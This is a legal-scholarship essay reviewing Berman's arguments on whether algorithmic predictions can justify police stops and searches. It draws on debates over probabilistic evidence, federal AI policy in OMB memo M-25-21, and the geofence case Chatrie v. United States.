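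By 2026 Coglianese was arguing, in *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, that refusing to use a tool proven superior would almost certainly be unlawful, but that a chatbot's answer cannot justify a major policy by itself. An agency can test a narrow tool on thousands of similar cases, but it sets only one national ozone limit, so there is no success rate to measure for that decision. Ascher, in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, reads a recent court decision, *Learned Societies*, as a similar warning against handing regulatory decisions to language models.

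### Can models explain themselves now?

Berman wrote in 2018 that explainable AI did not yet exist but might in the future. This was too strong even then, since she cited a paper proposing a method. Coglianese describes several methods. In one, researchers shuffle the values of a single feature, such as age, and see how much worse the predictions become. Another estimates how much each feature contributed to one person's result. These methods would help a defendant find out whether an irrelevant fact affected a score, but they don't show that the pattern behind the score reflects a real cause.

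Newer systems can also give reasons in ordinary language. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) warns that overworked officials could simply approve a recommendation that comes with a ready-made justification. Berman's article does not discuss such systems, but they pose a problem for her argument. She defended police explanations because an officer must offer a valid reason for a stop, even if it was not the real motive. A computer can produce a plausible reason for almost any decision. If the real motive doesn't matter, it is hard to say why the computer's reason should count for less than an officer's. Her argument would be stronger if it required the stated reason to be the one that produced the decision.

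The opacity premise is therefore weaker than it was in 2018, but it has not disappeared. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) reports growing concern that AI will make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. Caputo (2026) proposes that courts defer more to agencies whose AI tools outsiders can audit. That would shift attention from why a tool reached a particular result to how well it works overall, which is closer to Coglianese's position than to Berman's.

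### What federal rules require

The main rules for civilian federal agencies are in M-25-21, a memo that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. The memo imposes extra duties on agencies that use "high-impact" AI, which Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* describes as AI whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. According to ML Strategies (2025), the category includes AI used in decisions about civil liberties, privacy, housing, credit and employment, and agencies must test such systems before using them.

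Agencies must also provide human oversight and offer remedies or appeals to people affected by the decisions, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. They can waive these requirements but must publicly report and justify the waivers. OMB requires agencies to stop using a system if they cannot properly reduce its risks.

The memo came seven years after Berman's article, so the comparison here is not from the article. Both single out decisions that can seriously harm people. But OMB allows AI in those decisions if agencies take precautions, whereas Berman would keep predictions out of the most constrained ones. The right to appeal partly addresses her concern, but it does little for someone who cannot find out what to appeal against.

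The words "principal basis" also leave room to argue that a human made the real decision. In August 2026, the government's personnel office said AI tools that help evaluate job applicants probably fall outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). If Berman is right that people lean too heavily on computer scores, some of those tools will influence hiring more than their classification suggests.

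The memo does not cover AI in national security systems, the field where Berman began. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reports that a separate directive urges national security agencies to speed up. The memo also does not bind state and local governments, which employ most of the judges who set bail and most of the police who plan patrols.

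## Can an accurate prediction justify a search?

In *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*, Berman (2020) asks whether a police officer violates the Fourth Amendment when she searches a car because a model predicts it is carrying drugs. The officer has stopped the car for rolling through a stoplight. When she runs the license plate, her computer shows the prediction, which comes from a model that is right 80 percent of the time. She opens the trunk and finds the drugs.

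Berman argues that a prediction must be accurate to justify a stop, search or arrest, but that no level of statistical likelihood is enough by itself. For example, an officer needs probable cause to open a car's trunk, which lawyers usually put somewhat below an even chance. An 80 percent likelihood is well above that, but Berman thinks the officer still needs some other reason to suspect this car.

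Berman does not say exactly what the 80 percent measures, which affects whether the officer has probable cause. Suppose one car in 100 contains drugs, and the model correctly classifies 80 percent of the cars with drugs and 80 percent of the cars without. Only about 4 percent of the cars it flags will contain drugs, and the officer plainly lacks probable cause. The example raises a difficult legal question only if four in five of the flagged cars contain drugs.

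### The rodeo and the blue bus

Berman treats the example of the patrol car's computer as a new form of an old dispute over probabilistic evidence, which gives only a statistical likelihood that some fact is true. Legal scholars have argued about such evidence for some fifty years, mostly using invented cases. In one, a rodeo sells 499 tickets but all 1,000 seats are filled, so any given spectator probably sneaked in. In another, a bus runs a driver off the road, and the driver sees only that it is blue. One company owns 80 percent of the blue buses in town, so the bus was probably one of theirs.

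A civil plaintiff normally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. The statistics meet that standard in both the rodeo and bus examples, yet courts routinely refuse to let a jury decide a case on such evidence, because it doesn't distinguish the particular spectator or bus from the others.

According to Berman, the same instinct applies to searches. If police know that nine out of ten men on one block sell drugs, they still cannot stop one of them on that basis alone. She cites *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963), in which an informant said that a "Blackie Toy" was selling heroin from his laundry on a San Francisco street. Agents arrested James Wah Toy, who had a laundry there, and the Supreme Court found no probable cause because nothing showed that he was the man the informant meant. But the agents had a vague tip and no reliable measurement of the odds, so Berman is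 extending cases like this to a situation the justices did not face.

### Dignity, autonomy and procedural justice

Berman extends them because individualized suspicion protects three interests besides catching criminals. The first is dignity, since a search exposes a person's private life, and the government should not do that to people it has no reason to suspect. The second is autonomy, by which Berman means that people should be searched because of what they do, not who they are or whom they know. The third is procedural justice, which requires officials to follow rules, give their reasons, and let people dispute them, partly because people judge from how they are treated whether they count as full members of society.

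Dignity adds little to the case against using accurate predictions to justify searches. Berman explains protecting dignity mainly as sparing innocent people from unjustified searches, and a more accurate model would spare more of them.

Her argument from autonomy is that people have free will and can always defy a prediction. This is a good reason not to punish someone for a crime that a computer predicts they will commit next year. It is a weaker reason not to search a car trunk for drugs, because the drugs are either already there or not, and the driver can no longer make the prediction false. The argument about reasons and challenges is the strongest of the three, and most of the article depends on it.

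### The case for using the numbers

Frederick Schauer, a legal philosopher, defended generalizations in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), which Berman discusses at length. His example is a town that bans pit bulls because they attack people more often than other breeds do. Owners of gentle pit bulls say the town should judge each dog individually, for instance by banning only dogs that have bitten someone. But that rule also generalizes, because whether a dog has bitten before doesn't settle whether it will bite in the future. Adding more detail narrows the category, but the judgment is still a generalization. If every judgment about a dog or a suspect generalizes from other cases, Schauer sees no reason to reject the accurate generalizations.

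In *Hassle* (2015), Jane Bambauer imagines a police officer who asks for warrants to search every dormitory room at Harvard College, citing a sound study that found illegal drugs in 60 percent of them. Any judge would refuse, though 60 percent is well above what probable cause seems to require. The usual explanation is that the evidence is not specific to any student. Bambauer finds this explanation empty, because police and judges always estimate odds from past experience, whether or not they admit it.

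Bambauer thinks the requirement has the useful side effect of limiting how many innocent people the police bother. Searching the rooms of all 6,000 students would mean searching about 2,400 who had no drugs. She would therefore have courts look at both the hit rate, which is the share of searches that find evidence, and the hassle rate, which is the chance that an innocent person in the relevant population gets searched. If the hassle rate is too high, police could pick at random from the people or places that meet the standard. Slobogin (2016), in *The Definition of Suspicion in an Era of Modern Policing*, describes a version of the example in which the officer lists ten rooms chosen by a random number generator and promises to search no others, and Bambauer would issue that warrant.

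Bambauer also thinks that case-by-case judgment hides bias. Officers can imagine or invent "nervousness" and "furtive movements," and they mostly report them in poor and minority neighborhoods. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man on death row in Georgia presented a study of more than 2,000 murder cases showing that the races of the killer and the victim strongly affected who received a death sentence. The Supreme Court accepted the study as valid but rejected his challenge because his jury had considered his own case. A search of Harvard dormitories would at least put some of the burden on people the police usually leave alone.

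Ric Simmons, another law professor, proposed in a 2016 article that courts set numerical thresholds for probable cause and reasonable suspicion. Other scholars have suggested about 33 percent for probable cause. A judge could then compare a model's past accuracy with the threshold, and in some cases would treat the prediction as one factor among several.

These proposals could spare many innocent people a search. Suppose that officers using their own judgment find drugs in 30 percent of the trunks they open, and officers using a model find them in 80 percent. For every 100 successful searches, the first group will also search about 233 innocent drivers, and the second will search 25. Berman accepts that models may well be more accurate than people, so she has to explain why it is worth searching about 208 more innocent drivers.

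### Does a number restrain the police?

Berman argues that a numerical threshold would do little to control officers. Justice Thurgood Marshall once listed traits that courts had accepted as signs of a drug courier, including getting off the plane first, last, and in the middle. With enough data, the government could find grounds to suspect almost anyone of something, such as jumping a subway turnstile or bringing Cuban cigars home from a trip, and officers would still choose whom to pursue. Ferguson (2015), in *Big Data and Predictive Reasonable Suspicion*, had similarly warned that data could turn reasonable suspicion from a protection against stops into a way of justifying them.

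This is a good objection to a low threshold on its own, especially for brief stops. But it doesn't answer Bambauer, who shares the worry and proposes random selection to address it. Berman replies that existing law forbids such arbitrary choices. Yet in 2018 she had compared predictive models to the fixed formula that helped persuade a court to allow New York's subway searches, because both limit officers' discretion. A random draw among equally suspicious people limits it in the same way, so Bambauer has the better argument on discretion and bias.

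### Is all evidence probabilistic?

Berman's answer to Schauer is more successful. She grants that every judgment relies on generalization, and even that "individualized" is more a legal conclusion than a description of the evidence. But a rule about dogs that have bitten people depends on something the particular dog did, while a rule about pit bulls depends only on breed. This distinction rules out a model that relies only on age or address, but not one that relies on how someone has been driving.

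Her deeper point is that a mistaken eyewitness calls for an explanation in a way that a mistaken statistical inference does not. Suppose an eyewitness identifies the bus that caused the accident, in conditions where witnesses are right 80 percent of the time. If she is wrong, people will want to know why. Perhaps it was dark, or she wasn't wearing her glasses. But if the only evidence is that one company owns 80 percent of the blue buses, and the bus belonged to someone else, there is nothing to explain, because the other 20 percent were never that company's buses.

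Philosophers call the witness's kind of support "normic," meaning that the belief would normally be true, and if it is false, something unusual must have happened. Smoke and the smell of marijuana coming from under a dormitory door give normic support for searching that room. A survey showing that 60 percent of rooms on campus contain drugs does not, because it gives no reason to search this room rather than the one next to it. So even if all evidence is probabilistic, some of it also explains the particular case, and the student can dispute that explanation, whereas a student who hears only the survey result can dispute only the survey.

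Berman also uses an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described a hit-and-run in a city where 85 percent of the taxis are green and 15 percent are blue. A witness who can tell the colors apart 80 percent of the time says the taxi was blue. People typically put the chance that she is right at 80 percent. It is only 41 percent, because there are many more green taxis to mistake for blue ones. When the researchers said instead that green taxis cause 85 percent of taxi accidents, people's answers came closer to 41 percent, apparently because a story about bad green-taxi drivers made them doubt the witness.

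Berman takes the taxi experiment to show that people judge evidence by the stories it supports, and that legal standards assume they will. The experiment also shows that stories mislead people. The subjects who ignored the number of green taxis were almost twice as confident as they should have been, and a judge who made that mistake would approve too many searches. These results support requiring an explanation and then checking it against the numbers.

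DNA evidence is a difficulty for Berman's thesis. In a footnote, she allows that some of it may be so reliable that it provides normic support, and that computer models might one day match it. If so, some level of likelihood is enough after all. A better reason to accept DNA is that it is a trace of what happened. If the suspect had never been at the scene, his DNA would normally not be there. David Enoch and other philosophers call this idea sensitivity. Berman mentions it only in passing, but it separates her examples well. Without marijuana in the room, there would normally be no smell, whereas the model would make the same prediction about the car if the trunk were empty.

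Some software would pass this test. Bambauer imagines a program that scans security video and recognizes drugs changing hands. It detects the sale itself, much as an eyewitness does, and an officer could replay the video for a judge. Berman's argument holds for programs that infer guilt from a profile, but she should have exempted programs that detect a crime.

### What computers add to the problem

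Berman thinks computer models make probabilistic evidence worse. They are often opaque, as she had argued in 2018, and they find correlations without explaining them. One model seemed very good at telling wolves from dogs until researchers found that it relied mostly on snow in the background of the pictures. The example is less discouraging than she suggests, because those researchers were testing a method for explaining models, and the method worked. A defendant with access to such a method might expose a similar mistake.

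Judges also have to consider all the circumstances, including ones that nobody thought to enter in a database. Lawyers argue about which facts should count toward probable cause, and each ruling helps settle what the standard means. A predictive score would leave lawyers much less to argue about.

Police find more crime wherever a model sends them, as Berman noted in 2018, and nobody learns what the same effort would have found on a college campus. A life insurance table, by contrast, has no effect on when a customer dies. The influence of police deployment on the data is a serious problem for models built from arrest records, but not for Bambauer's dormitory study, whose measure of drug possession doesn't depend on where police have searched.

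Courts already accept evidence from radar guns, DNA tests and drug-sniffing dogs, though few people could explain how they work. Berman says these establish facts, such as how fast a car was going, while a predictive model decides whether many facts add up to suspicion. Her opening example doesn't fit this distinction, because whether there are drugs in the trunk is also a question of fact. The sensitivity test distinguishes the dog from the model more convincingly, since a trained dog reacts to the smell from the particular car.

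The Supreme Court's treatment of police profiles gives Berman firmer support. Rich (2016) explains in *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* that facts gain no extra weight from being in an agency's profile, and that a judge has to decide independently whether they justify suspicion. If courts treated a model's score the same way, the officer would have to name the facts behind it, and the 80 percent figure would not help her.

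### How the position changed after 2018

In the earlier article, Berman left open whether police could use predictions for stops that require only reasonable suspicion. She thought people could reasonably group such stops either with patrols, where predictions are suitable, or with arrests, where they are not. The 2020 article concludes that stops, searches and arrests all require individualized suspicion, which statistics alone cannot supply.

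The two arguments also rest on different grounds. Much of the 2018 argument concerned features of machine learning, so it would be weaker if models became easy to understand. Better technology does less to weaken the later argument, which would apply even to a perfectly clear calculation on paper.

But the two articles leave a gap. Berman said in 2018 that police could let a model direct their attention to people with certain driving patterns, and she did not withdraw this in 2020. Suppose the model picks out a car and an officer follows it until the driver rolls through a stoplight. The stop is lawful whatever the officer's real motive, under *Whren v. United States* (1996). The officer may then walk a drug dog around the car, as long as this doesn't prolong the stop, and an alert from a reliable dog can supply probable cause to open the trunk. The officer followed the driver because of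 the prediction, but no judge needs to hear about it. Berman's rule would do more if police had to disclose when a prediction had led them to someone.

### Chatrie and the phones near the bank

The Supreme Court has not decided whether an accurate prediction can by itself establish probable cause. Its main recent ruling on suspicion drawn from bulk data is about geofence warrants, which police use to obtain records of the phones that were near a crime. Macdonald (2026), in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*, notes that these warrants reverse the logic of most investigations, because police start with a place and a time and then look for a suspect in the data.

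The U.S. Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) began with the 2019 robbery of a Virginia credit union by a man who had seemed to be talking on a cell phone. A warrant required Google to provide anonymous location data for every phone within 150 meters, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. Officers narrowed the list, received two hours of location data for the remaining phones, and then obtained the identities of three users. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and headed toward a residential neighborhood right after it.

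The Court held that obtaining Chatrie's data was a search. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it had already required a warrant for phone records covering a longer period. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) identifies the new issue as whether a few hours of data count as well. The justices left the lower courts to decide whether this warrant met the probable cause and particularity requirements, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* (2026).

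Chatrie's case is easier for the police than Berman's example. A location record shows where a phone has been, and his movements were consistent with a robber arriving and leaving. Her argument is stronger against the first request, which covered everyone nearby, including anyone at the church next door. Police had no reason to suspect most of them beyond their location. But a search warrant requires only that evidence is likely to be in the place searched, not that the owner of that place is a suspect. The lower courts could therefore uphold the warrant without saying that being near a crime makes someone suspicious.

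The ruling does reduce one danger Berman described in 2020, that the government could collect a great deal of personal data without any Fourth Amendment limit. Police who want to feed phone location histories into a predictive model now generally need a warrant to get them from a company like Google. The court did not decide how much weight a model's conclusions deserve once police have obtained the data lawfully.
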